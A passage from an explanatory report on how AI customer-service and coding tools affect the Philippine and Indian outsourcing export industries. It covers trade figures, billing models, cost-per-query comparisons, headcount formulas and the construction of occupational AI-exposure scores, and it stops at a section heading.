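# AI and the economies that export call-center, back-office and IT work

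## The countries and what they sell

In offshore office work, a company in one country pays people in another to work for it by phone and internet. An American who calls her bank about a lost card may reach an agent in Manila, and engineers in Bengaluru may maintain the software that issues the new one. India and the Philippines have large industries that do this work, and there are smaller ones in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. AI systems can now hold customer conversations, process documents and write software, which is most of what these industries sell.

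Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying an outside firm, often abroad, to run office tasks such as customer service, payroll or claims handling. A call center, which the industry prefers to call a "contact center", answers customers by phone, chat or email. The back office does work that customers never see, such as invoicing, data entry and bookkeeping. IT services means writing, running and maintaining software for client companies. The Philippine industry calls all of this, plus animation and game development, IT-BPM (information technology and business process management), and its statistics cover all of it.

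### Why the work moved

Companies send this work abroad mainly because pay is lower there. Cucio and Hennig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, cite an estimate that offshoring cuts a client's costs by 20 to 40 percent, even after setup costs. They date the start of the Philippine industry to 1992 and attribute its growth to cheap labor, government support and a young, English-speaking workforce. Close cultural ties with the United States, which once ruled the islands, helped especially with telephone work, because callers notice accent and idiom.

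India also had English speakers, and its large supply of engineering graduates pulled its industry toward software. In both countries the business depended on cheap international telecommunications. Undersea fiber-optic cables cut the cost of carrying calls and files across oceans, so workers no longer had to be near their customers. In the year to March 2026, Indian companies delivered 91.7 percent of their software services exports remotely and the rest by sending staff to clients, according to the central bank survey reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026).

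Manila is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of New York, so a software or bookkeeping team there can finish a job while the client sleeps. But call-center agents have to work nights to serve American customers.

### How the money travels

An American insurer that moves its customer calls to the Philippines might sign a contract with an outsourcer, often a multinational with a sales office in the United States and a subsidiary in Manila, and pay it in dollars. The outsourcer keeps some of that money outside the Philippines for sales, management and profit. The rest goes to the Manila subsidiary, which changes dollars into pesos and pays wages, rent, electricity and tax.

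Only the money that reaches the Philippine subsidiary counts as the country's export receipts, the foreign currency that residents earn from services sold abroad. Remittances, the money that migrants send home, are counted separately. Both bring in dollars and appear in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world.

How much of the money goes to workers is less clear. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), from IBPAP, the industry's main trade association, puts 2025 revenue from call-center and business-process services at $20,100 per worker, or about 1.16 million pesos at the year's average exchange rate. That covers supervisors, offices, equipment, tax and profit as well as the agent's pay.

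In India, the outsourcing company is often Indian. Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, for example, sell to foreign clients under their own names. Some of the money still stays abroad, because Indian companies also sell through foreign subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries did $17.9 billion of local business in the same year. The central bank's survey lists this separately from the $221.4 billion that Indian companies exported.

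A multinational can also bypass outsourcing firms by opening its own office in Manila or Hyderabad, hiring the staff and covering the costs itself. The industry calls such an office a global capability center, or GCC. The host country still receives dollars much as before, but the outsourcing firms lose a customer.

### Three ways to bill

The contract determines who benefits when the work gets cheaper, which matters a good deal to a country that depends on the revenue. Suppose a client pays $20,000 a year for each of 100 agents, or $2 million in total, and each agent answers 10,000 queries a year. (The numbers are invented, though the price is near the Philippine average.) An AI tool then lets 80 agents answer the same number of queries.

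Under a contract that charges per worker or per hour, the bill drops to $1.6 million. The client gets the whole gain, the outsourcer loses a fifth of its revenue, and the country loses up to $400,000 of export receipts, unless the client spends the saving on more work. An outsourcer paid this way has little reason to adopt the tool quickly.

A fixed-price contract sets one sum for the whole job, here $2 million for the year. The outsourcer keeps the money it saves on wages for the 20 agents it no longer needs, but only until renewal, when the client or a rival bidder will push the price down. It also pays for any cost overrun.

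Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays per result, such as $2 for each query resolved. Revenue stays at $2 million as long as the price per query holds, and the outsourcer again keeps the saving. But the outsourcer earns nothing on queries that the tool fails to resolve or that the client's own software answers before they reach the outsourcer.

Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches the client as a lower price. It is complete in the hourly case and, for a while, zero in the other two. Export receipts can therefore hold steady while 20 jobs disappear, so a country's dollar earnings are a poor guide to employment in the industry. If the outsourcer is foreign-owned, the saving may also leave the country as profit.

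Indian technology services firms have traditionally billed for hours worked. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy think tank, describes the industry as moving toward payment for results and urges firms to go further. It also recommends aiming for efficiency gains of 70 percent or more. If that meant 70 percent more output per hour, the same work would take about 41 percent fewer hours, and any firm still billing by the hour would lose a large share of its revenue from that work.

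### The Philippine industry

The Philippine industry earned $40.3 billion in 2025 and employed 1.89 million people, by IBPAP's count, up from $22.9 billion and 1.15 million in 2016. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, put the sector at 8.2 percent of GDP in 2024 but only 3.8 percent of employment. The jobs have spread beyond the capital region to cities such as Cebu, Iloilo, Bacolod and Davao, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*.

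"Contact center and business process services" brought in $33.9 billion and employed 1.68 million people, or 84 percent of revenue and 89 percent of jobs. The segment also includes accounting, human resources and "trust and safety" work, which is mostly the review of online content. These figures are therefore an upper limit on the call-center share, although people often quote them as the share itself. In 2026 the segment's trade group, the Contact Center Association of the Philippines, became the Customer Xperience Association. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine contact center industry seen growing beyond $35 billion in 2026* (2026) links the change to the growing role of AI.

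IT and digital services account for another $6.1 billion and 190,000 workers. Animation and game development together total under $200 million. IBPAP also lists health care services (200,000 workers) and in-house centers (270,000 workers and $8.7 billion), but these overlap with the call-center, IT, animation and game categories, which already add up to almost the whole total. In-house centers earn $32,300 per worker, about 60 percent more than the call-center and business-process segment, which is one reason the industry wants more of them.

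The customers are also concentrated. North America buys 65 to 70 percent of what the industry sells, Europe 15 to 20 percent, and the Asia-Pacific region about 15 percent. Banks and insurers are the largest group of buyers that IBPAP names, at a little under a quarter, followed by retailers, technology and telecom companies, and health care. IBPAP still expects growth, but the low end of the 2028 outlook it published in July, 1.85 million workers, is slightly below today's headcount (IBPAP 2026).

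### The Indian industry

India's industry is several times larger and much more varied. Nasscom, the country's technology trade association, estimated the industry's revenue for FY26 (April 2025 to March 2026) at $315 billion in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). IT services made up $149 billion, engineering and product research $63 billion, business process work $59 billion, software products $23 billion and hardware $21 billion. The industry employed 5.95 million people, according to Dataquest's *Nasscom outlook*.

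India exported $246 billion of the $315 billion and sold the remaining $69 billion at home. If nearly all of the hardware stays in India, domestic sales of software and services come to about $48 billion. The home market gives Indian firms some protection if foreign demand falls, but it is small compared with exports.

The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gives a smaller export figure, the $221.4 billion cited above. Its survey drew replies from 2,363 companies that account for about 89 percent of the estimated total. IT services earned $147 billion, business process outsourcing $56 billion, engineering services $12 billion and software products $6.4 billion. India's BPO exports are therefore larger than the entire Philippine industry. It is unclear how much of that is telephone work. The bank's tables for the previous year put $42.3 billion of $55.8 billion in BPO exports under "other",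 with finance and accounting the largest named line at $8.2 billion.

The United States bought 54.1 percent of India's FY26 exports in the survey, and Europe bought 31.8 percent, about half of which went to the United Kingdom. India therefore depends on American demand somewhat less than the Philippines does, but a slump in that demand would hurt both countries.

In-house centers have taken a growing part of the Indian business. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) compared the revenue of the ten largest listed IT companies with the country's software services exports. The ratio peaked at 71.9 percent in FY18 and fell to 45.8 percent in FY26, the lowest in 20 years. The newspaper offers in-house centers as one possible explanation, but the ratio can't confirm this because some of the companies' sales never pass through India. Hiring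 also suggests a shift toward in-house centers, which accounted for a large portion of the roughly 135,000 jobs the industry added in FY26, according to Kelkar (2026), in *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom*.

### Is it the main export?

Whether this work is the main export of the Philippines or India, as politicians and journalists often say, depends on what it is compared with. The fairest comparison takes every figure from the balance of payments. The Philippine figures appear in the Daily Guardian's *Philippine BOP swings to deficit in 2025* (2026). The Indian figures appear in the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026), except the software figure, which comes from Business Standard.

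| Receipts, billions of US dollars | Philippines, 2025 | India, FY26 |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore office work | 33.5 | 203.7 |
| All services exports | 51.5 | 421.3 |
| Goods exports | 63.4 | 446.1 |
| Remittances | 35.6 | up to 155.3 |

The Philippine remittance figure covers cash sent through banks. The Indian one is all "secondary income", which is mostly remittances but includes other transfers.

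India and the Philippines both earn more from exporting goods than from exporting office work. Office work makes up 65 percent of services exports in the Philippines and close to half in India. It makes up about 29 percent of all goods and services exports in the Philippines and 23 percent in India, so the Philippines depends on it more, even though India earns six times as much from it.

Whether office work or electronics is the larger Philippine export depends on the statistics used. The balance of payments puts electronics exports at $25.2 billion, well below office work. *Philippine Electronics Export Performance December 2025*, from the industry association SEIPI, puts them at $49.6 billion, well above it. The larger figure comes from customs-based trade statistics, which count goods that cross the border regardless of who owns them. The balance of payments leaves out goods that do not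 change owner, and Philippine plants assemble many chips for foreign firms, which probably explains most of the gap. Chip assembly also uses imported parts, while nearly all of a call center's costs are local pay, rent and power, so more of each dollar of office exports stays in the country.

In the Philippines, exported office work brings in about as much foreign exchange as remittances. AMRO ranks the sector second to remittances, and the central bank's 2025 figures put it $2 billion behind. IBPAP's own figure of $40.3 billion would put it ahead. In India, software services bring in at least $48 billion more than remittances. These industries are the largest services export in both countries, but they are the main export only if one counts each type of goods separately and chooses the statistics carefully.

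### The smaller exporters

Other countries compete for the same contracts, mostly on language and time zone. Tabile, in *IBPAP cautiously optimistic for IT-BPM sector in 2026*, quotes a warning to the Philippine industry that global companies now also go to Egypt, South Africa, Colombia and Costa Rica, among others. Colombia and Costa Rica offer Spanish speakers who work during the American day. South Africa has English speakers and keeps nearly the same hours as Britain and western Europe. Egypt keeps similar hours and has Arabic speakers. Kenya and Jamaica also sell English-language services, and Jamaica is within an hour of New York time.

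None of them rivals India or the Philippines, which the same article describes as still the major players. But a small industry can matter a lot in a small economy, and a country that entered the business recently probably has more jobs in simple customer service than in the specialized work that takes years to build up.

### Voice work and code

The countries face different risks because they sell different services. The Philippines sells call-center work and routine processing, mostly to one region, and nearly nine in ten of the industry's workers are in that segment. Cucio and Hennig recall that before the pandemic the industry was reassured by AI's inability to show empathy, solve a caller's problem or hold a conversation in English. It no longer has that reassurance. When a client's software resolves a query by itself, no agent in the Philippines handles it, and the client can automate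 one type of query at a time without waiting for a large project to end. Many agents would also find it hard to move into IT work, since the country's IT segment employs only about one worker for every nine in call-center and business-process work.

Indian firms sell mainly software work, so AI affects their revenue differently. Clients still need working systems even when a tool writes and tests the code, and someone still has to decide what to build, connect it to old systems and answer for failures. But the tool reduces the hours of work, and many contracts bill by the hour. Cheaper software may also lead clients to order more of it, which has no obvious equivalent in customer service, since few people want to call their insurer more often. A multinational whose engineers have become more productive may also find it easier to keep the work in its own center in India. Indian outsourcers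 could then lose business without India losing it. The Philippines has only part of this protection, because such centers make up a fifth to a quarter of its industry.

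## How cheaper software changes demand for offshore workers

Cheaper software can eliminate jobs in an exporting country or bring it more work, depending on which workers the software undercuts and how much more work clients order when the price falls.

### Home worker, offshore worker or software

A client with a customer query to answer can pay someone at home, someone offshore, or for software. Price alone is a bad guide because somebody has to check the cheap answer and redo it when it is wrong. The model of task choice in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) therefore compares the cost of an acceptable result. Let w be the cost of having a person do the whole task, c the cost of the software, including its failed attempts, and v the share of the person's work that remains as review and correction. Using software costs c + vw in total, so it is cheaper than using the person when c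 is less than (1 − v)w. That cutoff rises with w, so software that is too expensive to replace an agent in Manila may still be cheap enough to replace one in Ohio.

Suppose a billing query takes an agent 12 minutes. The median American customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the query costs $4.31 in wages, before benefits, desks and supervisors. The Philippine industry's revenue of $20,100 per worker comes to about $10 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, or $2.00 for the query, including the desk and supervisor. Adding 50 cents (a guess) for the client's cost of managing an overseas contractor brings the total to $2.50.

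One example of the software is Fin, an AI system that answers customer queries. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the price as $0.99 per resolution, and counts a query as resolved when the customer asks for no further help after the last AI answer. Some of those customers have given up or will call again. Suppose a person therefore has to redo one in five resolved queries, which makes v 0.2.

| Cost of one 12-minute query | Person alone | Software at $0.99 | Software at $3.00 |
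|---|---|---|---|
| American worker answers or corrects | $4.31 | $1.85 | $3.86 |
| Philippine worker answers or corrects | $2.50 | $1.49 | $3.50 |

On these assumptions, the software undercuts the American worker when its fee per query is below $3.45 and the Filipino worker when it is below $2.00. A 99-cent fee would therefore undercut both, while a fee between the two thresholds, such as $3, would take work only from the home country.

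A client that can get the query answered in Manila for $2.50 should not be paying $4.31, but plenty of work stays at home because a law or contract requires it, customers object to foreign agents, or the company is too small to manage an outsourcer. Software gets around some of these obstacles.

Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, forecasts that by 2030 each AI resolution will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data center costs to rise, queries to become more complex and AI vendors to stop subsidizing their customers. Offshore workers could then win back some of the short queries they are losing at today's prices. Gartner's announcement contains no calculation, though, and competition between vendors could hold the fee down. The cutoff also depends on the offshore rate. The rates in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), which come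 from industry guides, run from $8.50 to $23 an hour, so $10 is near the bottom. At $15, the Filipino worker's cutoff rises from $2.00 to $2.80, and more than half of the protected range disappears.

Low pay also protects offshore workers less on long queries. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied technical support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose chats averaged 40 minutes. Before these agents had an AI assistant, they resolved about two queries an hour, which comes to $5.50 per query by the arithmetic above. The difficulty of the queries protects this work, because software at $3 per query would cost less unless a person had to redo more than about 45 percent of its answers.

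Set-up costs are another reason for a client to automate at home first. At a fee of 99 cents, the software saves $2.46 on each American query and $1.01 on each Philippine one, so a $1 million installation would pay for itself after about 400,000 queries at home or about a million offshore.

The two places differ in their tasks as well as in what a person costs. Companies tended to send offshore the work that was easiest to write down, hand over and check, and those qualities also make work cheap to automate, so v in the formula is lower for that work. This could outweigh the wage difference, and the best evidence on software jobs weakly suggests that it does.

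In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 multinational firms that already kept their code on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects. Some bought GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, earlier than others because their scheduled contract reviews came sooner, which made it possible to separate the tool's effect from other changes at the firms. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring fell 29 percent within a year, while departures did not rise and technical headcount did not change. Hiring did not shift toward India, and there is weak evidence that it slowed slightly more there than at headquarters. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions, and they cover the multinationals' own staff rather than the Indian outsourcers that sell to them.

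Back-office work is often a series of steps, such as reading a claim, looking up the policy, working out the payment and writing the letter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a theory in which whether software does a step depends on the neighboring steps as well as on its own cost. A client may let software do a step that a clerk could do for less, because passing the work back and forth is expensive. As software becomes more reliable at the neighboring steps, the clerk's step can move to software but not back to the clerk. Low wages for one step therefore give offshore workers little protection if the steps on either side are easy to automate.

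AI can also make offshore workers better value for clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved agents' English, particularly outside the United States. Better English reduces misunderstandings, which are one reason clients have some queries handled in their own country.

### What a productivity gain does to jobs

If AI only assists and an agent still handles every query, each agent gets through A times as many queries as before, and the labor per query falls by the same factor. The 15 percent gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured means A = 1.15.

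How much of this reaches the client depends on the pass-through, f. The price falls to A^(−f) of its old level, so it drops by the full gain when f is 1 and stays put when f is 0. The client responds by ordering more, according to the demand elasticity, e, and the number of queries is multiplied by A^(fe). Headcount is the number of queries divided by queries per agent. Revenue is queries times price. That gives three multipliers:

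- headcount: A^(fe − 1)
- revenue: A^(f(e − 1))
- revenue per worker: A^(1 − f)

With A = 1.15 they work out as follows.

| Pass-through (f) | Elasticity (e) | Headcount | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −6.7% | −6.7% | no change |
| 1 | 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1 | 1.5 | +7.2% | +7.2% | no change |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −10.0% | −3.4% | +7.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −6.7% | no change | +7.2% |
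| 0.5 | 1.5 | −3.4% | +3.6% | +7.2% |
| 0 | any | −13.0% | no change | +15.0% |

An outsourcer avoids cutting jobs only if f, the share of the gain passed on to the client, times e, the elasticity of demand, is at least 1. If the client gets the whole gain, an elasticity of 1 is enough, but if the outsourcer keeps half, the elasticity must be 2. Keeping more of the gain therefore raises the outsourcer's margin but leaves it with fewer jobs. In the earlier billing example, where 100 agents became 80, e is 0.

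Revenue per worker depends only on the productivity gain and how much of it the seller keeps, so a rise doesn't show that jobs are safe. The president of the Philippine call-center association forecasts revenue of 1.3 to 1.36 million pesos per worker in 2026, up from 1.23 million, and credits AI with letting firms charge more, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026). But the association's own totals for 2026, 2.20 trillion pesos and 1.73 million workers, work out to 1.27 million pesos per worker. That is about 2 percent more than the 2025 figure calculated the same way, and ordinary increases in contract prices could account for it.

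The formula assumes one kind of work, constant wages and a free tool. If the outsourcer instead pays a software fee equal to 5 percent of what each agent costs, and passes on the rest of the savings, the price of a query falls by 8.7 percent rather than 13 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, jobs then fall by 0.3 percent instead of rising by 7.2 percent.

The elasticity is the most important number and the hardest to estimate. If service becomes cheaper, a company might keep its phone lines open all night or answer in more languages. Manila Bulletin reports growing demand from small and medium-sized businesses overseas, which is consistent with an elasticity above zero but does not show that it reaches 1.

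The effect on demand also depends on whether competitors have the same software. An outsourcer that cuts its price alone can take clients from its rivals, so demand for its services may respond strongly to the cut. When every outsourcer cuts its price, none gains market share, and sales grow only if clients buy more outsourced work overall. Philippine firms hope to use AI to win business from India, but Indian firms can buy the same software. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that if AI is available everywhere, an industry that adopts it may have little room to sell more abroad.

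In the model of legal services in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), cheaper expertise does not necessarily lower suppliers' prices or lead clients to bring work in-house. A company does recurring work itself only if it has enough to justify maintaining the capability, and it may instead move work from premium firms to cheaper ones. That shift would help offshore suppliers, provided clients accept AI-assisted work whose quality they find hard to judge.

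### When the software does the whole task

The formula does not apply when no agent touches the query. Fin resolves 76 percent of queries on average, according to Salesforce (2026), which bought the company in September. If, as before, a person redoes one resolved query in five, people handle the 24 percent that the software never resolves and another 15 percent that it gets wrong, so 61 percent of the work disappears.

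The price of a query falls by much less than the labor it requires. In the Philippine example, the average price drops from $2.50 to $1.73, or 31 percent, because part of the saving goes to the software vendor. To keep every agent employed, the number of queries would have to grow to more than two and a half times its old level. Even if the client gets the whole price cut, this requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.6, compared with 1 when the tool is free and only assists agents.

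Salesforce's figure is an average for its own customers, and software answering a bank's telephone line would probably have a lower success rate. If the software resolved only 30 percent of queries, far fewer jobs would be at risk, but the elasticity needed to save them would still be about 2.1. Demand for customer service would have to respond very strongly to price to reach that level.

### The work that AI creates

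Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work on tasks underlies most of this theory, distinguish several effects of automation. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks and reduce demand for the people who did them. In the productivity effect, the product gets cheaper, buyers want more of it, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines haven't taken over. In the headcount formula, dividing by A represents displacement and multiplying by A^(fe) represents the productivity effect. The formula leaves out their new-task effect, where technology creates work that people do better than machines.

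*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), in its review of earlier work, stresses that innovators can choose to automate existing tasks or create new ones. Companies elsewhere design most of the AI systems that the Philippines and India buy, so the two countries have little influence over that choice.

These countries face a further difficulty because the jobs that AI creates may be abroad. In a closed economy, the jobs it destroys and creates are at least in the same country. But when an American insurer saves money on calls to Manila, it may lower its premiums or hire more underwriters in Connecticut, so workers are displaced in the Philippines while much of the productivity effect occurs in the United States.

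Some of the new tasks AI creates go to poorer countries. Manila Bulletin reports that Philippine firms are hiring prompt engineers, AI model trainers and compliance specialists, though some entry-level jobs have disappeared. In more basic jobs, people label training data, check AI output and sometimes stand in for software that does not work. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) studied this work through interviews with 215 people in Madagascar, most of them workers, and 2,428 questionnaires from workers in Spain and Latin America.

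They found that some of these workers have ordinary jobs in firms and others do piecework through online platforms, with weak bargaining power in both cases. According to the value-chain research they draw on, this is partly because a few large buyers can play many suppliers off against one another, which holds down pay and keeps suppliers from moving into better work. Their fieldwork, from 2018 to 2022, can't show how many such jobs AI will create, but it gives a reason to doubt that new tasks will pay as well as the call-center work they replace.

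### Can service exports still make a country richer?

For most of the last century, poor countries that became rich did so largely through manufacturing. Factories could employ millions of people with little schooling, and they sold to the whole world. Dani Rodrik, a development economist at Harvard, has argued that this route is narrowing because countries now start losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than the early industrializers did. Office work for foreign clients looked like a substitute. Richard Baldwin, a trade economist, made the optimistic case in *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) and later work that digital tools would let "telemigrants" do office jobs in rich countries without leaving home, and that poorer countries might grow as India had, by exporting services. He also expected software to compete for the same jobs, and the argument now depends on how fast it does.

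The Philippines has relied heavily on services. Tourism, finance and office work for export drove its recovery from the pandemic, while a thin manufacturing base limits what it can gain as companies move their supply chains, according to AMRO's *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (2025). AMRO also warns that AI threatens low-value outsourcing work.

The jobs pay well by Philippine standards. The Philippine Statistics Authority (2023) put average annual compensation in the industry at 440,411 pesos in 2021. Full-time workers in formal businesses averaged 21,544 pesos a month in 2024, or about 259,000 a year, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025). Compensation probably includes more than wages, which would make the real gap narrower, but the industry's figure is also three years older, which probably understates the gap.

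Rodrik's objection applies with or without AI. Exported services need skills that most workers in poor countries lack, so the industry can't employ enough of them. He would put more effort into raising productivity in the services where most people already work, such as shops, restaurants and care. Employment figures support him. The Philippine industry employs under 4 percent of the country's workers, and India's employs about 1 percent. AI strengthens his case if it removes entry-level jobs first, because those are open to people without specialized training.

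Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from half a century of integration into the world economy. These countries have sold their abundant labor, and labor-saving technology makes that labor worth less. The new technologies also tend to produce a few dominant firms, mostly in rich countries. The paper predates current chatbots and concerns developing countries in general. It gives a reason to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size for an exporter of office work.

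### Who keeps the saving

A Philippine outsourcer that replaces an agent with foreign software pays a fee abroad instead of a wage at home. The country gains only if the outsourcer's profit rises by enough to make up for the lost wage.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models an economy in which exporters and local service firms can buy AI agents from abroad. He assumes that wages have already fallen as far as workers will accept, so further automation reduces working hours. The effect on the country's value added depends mainly on the share of the saving that the AI supplier keeps. Based on Brazil's national accounts, further automation in local services reduces value added if that share is above about 0.15, even if the software costs almost nothing to run. For exporters, the threshold is higher, at about 0.66, because lower costs let them sell more abroad and earn the foreign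 currency to pay for the software.

In the Fin example, the software costs 99 cents and replaces Philippine work worth $2.00 after corrections, so its supplier keeps at most about half of the saving. A share that large would be harmful in local services. For exporters it would leave the question open, since harm becomes certain only at 0.66, but lower shares can still do harm if the software is not cheap enough.

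Levy Yeyati had no data on actual supplier shares or on the tasks that firms have automated, and Brazil is not a major seller of office work. His comparison also holds export prices constant. When prices fall, as they would if every outsourcer passed its gains on to clients, exports have to grow more to protect income. The exporters' advantage disappears if the foreign client buys the software itself.

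Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports AI from a company with market power. The company can charge for each use and a fixed fee for access. Displaced workers' wages can fall when cheap AI arrives, and their living costs can rise when the supplier raises its price. A government that caps one fee pushes the supplier toward the other, so it would have to regulate both. Their main model leaves out exports, and they expect a sudden fall in labor-intensive exports to make the outcome worse.

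Software suppliers may also gain bargaining power over time. In Levy Yeyati's account, a country that stops doing a task by hand gradually loses the skill, so going back becomes more expensive and the supplier can charge more at the next contract renewal. The same logic applies to a foreign client that closes its Manila team. If software prices rise as Gartner expects, human agents may again cost less than the software, but the client would first have to pay to recruit and train them.

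## Estimates of which outsourced jobs AI could do

The calculations in the previous section depend on how much of a job software can do. For most occupations nobody has measured this directly, so economists use exposure scores, which rate how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Most published figures for the share of Philippine jobs "at risk" come from such scores.

### How an exposure score is built

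Cucio and Hennig start from a score that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It covers ten AI applications, including speech recognition, translation, reading comprehension and image generation, but also strategy games and the recognition of instruments in music. The score also uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the abilities each job requires and how important each one is. To link the two, respondents to a large online survey rated how relevant each application is to each ability.

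For each ability, the ten ratings add up to a number, a. An occupation's exposure is the average of a over all its abilities, with a weight, w, for how prevalent and important each ability is in the job:

exposure = Σ(w × a) / Σw

If the ratings added up to 6 for understanding speech and 1 for manual dexterity (invented numbers), a job that is 90 percent listening and 10 percent handwork would score 5.5, and a job that is 20 percent listening and 80 percent handwork would score 2. The method scores 774 occupations. It doesn't test AI systems on actual work, and its list of applications predates ChatGPT.

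High exposure can mean that AI will replace a worker or that it will help her. Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF therefore added a complementarity score in 2023. It is a weighted average of six features of a job, also from O*NET: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, criticality (roughly, how much harm a mistake could do), routine and skills. Lawyers and telemarketers both work with words, but people are less willing to let software argue a court case than make a sales call, so lawyers score high and telemarketers low. The score partly reflects custom and law, which can change even when the technology doesn't.

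The last step turns both scores into categories. Occupations above the median for exposure count as "high exposure", and those above the median for complementarity count as "high complementarity". About half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed however capable AI is, and doubling every score would not change which ones. The method measures a country's mix of jobs, meaning how many of its people work in the more exposed half of occupations.

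### What the scores show for the Philippines

Cucio and Hennig matched the scores to the Philippine labor force survey of October 2022. The survey has 183,602 records, about 80,000 of them for employed people, and sorts jobs into 436 occupations. Cucio and Hennig found that 36 percent of workers are in highly exposed occupations, and that 61 percent of these workers are in jobs that also have high complementarity. The other 39 percent, or 14 percent of the workforce, are in exposed jobs with low complementarity, which Cucio and Hennig consider at risk of displacement.

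Women are much more exposed than men, because more of them work in clerical, service and sales jobs, while more men work in farming, trades and machine work. College graduates are more exposed than other workers but also hold more of the high-complementarity jobs. Exposure hardly varies with age, though older workers are more often managers and so hold more high-complementarity jobs. Among types of employer, government has the most exposed workers, because it employs many teachers and bookkeeping clerks.

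Among service industries, outsourcing has the highest proportion of workers whose jobs have high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. Cucio and Hennig define outsourcing by the statistical code for office support, which includes call centers. Under that code, 73 percent of workers are classified as "contact center information clerks". Software firms have a different code, so the result covers the call-center side of the industry but leaves out most of its IT work.

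Outsourcing employs only about 3 percent of Philippine workers. Even if all of them were among the 14 percent of workers at risk, they would make up about a fifth of that group. Most of the group are secretaries, bookkeepers and office clerks who work for Philippine employers, which may adopt AI much later than American banks do.

The paper puts the sector's size in 2023 at 7.4 percent of GDP in its summary and 8.1 percent in its description of the industry. The description also gives 2023 revenue as $35.5 billion, up 9 percent from the year before. That implies 2022 revenue of about $32.6 billion, or 7.4 percent of 2023 GDP. The smaller figure therefore probably divides 2022 revenue by 2023 GDP, and 8.1 percent is the better number. Both figures compare sales with GDP, which counts only value added, so the sector's actual share of GDP is somewhat lower.

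The estimated share of jobs at risk also depends heavily on how finely the data divide jobs. For comparisons with other countries, Cucio and Hennig had to use data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency, that sort jobs into only 43 occupations.

| Share of workers, percent | Philippines, 436 occupations | Philippines, 43 occupations | Other emerging Asia, 43 occupations | Advanced Asia, 43 occupations |
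|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | 22 | 10 | 9 | 24 |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 14 | 27 | 18 | 26 |
| Low exposure | 64 | 63 | 73 | 50 |

With the coarser data, total exposure hardly changes, but the at-risk share nearly doubles. The broad groups mix very different jobs. For example, "sales workers" includes both market vendors and people who sell by telephone, so a single score for the whole group is bound to misclassify many of them.

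The paper gives no separate figure for India. It groups India under "other emerging Asia", where 18 percent of workers are at risk, compared with 27 percent in the Philippines on the same data. The gap is plausible because India has many farm and construction workers, whose exposure is low. But the 18 percent figure is little help in judging India's IT industry, which is too small to affect a national average much. A useful estimate would require scoring the industry's own occupations, from junior testers to project managers, and weighting them by headcount.

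### Where the 89 percent comes from

Discussions of Philippine outsourcing often include a much larger estimate, that 89 percent of its workers are at high risk of automation. Cucio and Hennig attribute it to a 2017 ILO study, but slides from the ILO's *ASEAN in Transformation* project credit it to a 2016 working paper and describe it as the share of wage workers in "BPO/call centres" at high risk. The same slides give 88 percent for garment workers in Cambodia, 85 percent for retail workers in Indonesia and 49 percent for all workers in the Philippines.

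In their working paper, Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh used a method that two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, developed in 2013 to estimate how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Frey and Osborne labeled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning specialists, and used a statistical model to extend the labels to the rest. An occupation counted as high risk if its probability of automation was at least 70 percent.

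According to Cucio and Hennig, the ILO expected cloud software and robotic process automation to change the industry. Cloud software lets companies store and analyze data on shared servers. Robotic process automation uses programs that follow fixed rules to do structured, repetitive work, such as copying entries from one system to another. Neither technology could answer unexpected questions from callers.

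The ILO project looked ahead to 2025, when the Philippine industry employed 64 percent more people than in 2016. The 89 percent figure was therefore badly wrong as a forecast of job losses, although it measured technical potential and Frey and Osborne had not given a date. Its failure is only weak evidence about current AI, which can do the conversational work that older tools could not. But anyone who quotes the figure as an estimate of what chatbots will do is relying on judgments that people made in 2013 about American jobs.

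The 73 percent figure from the labor force survey is a better basis for a claim about the sector. At least that share of workers in Philippine office support are in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity, but this does not mean that 73 percent will lose their jobs.

### How much the scores disagree

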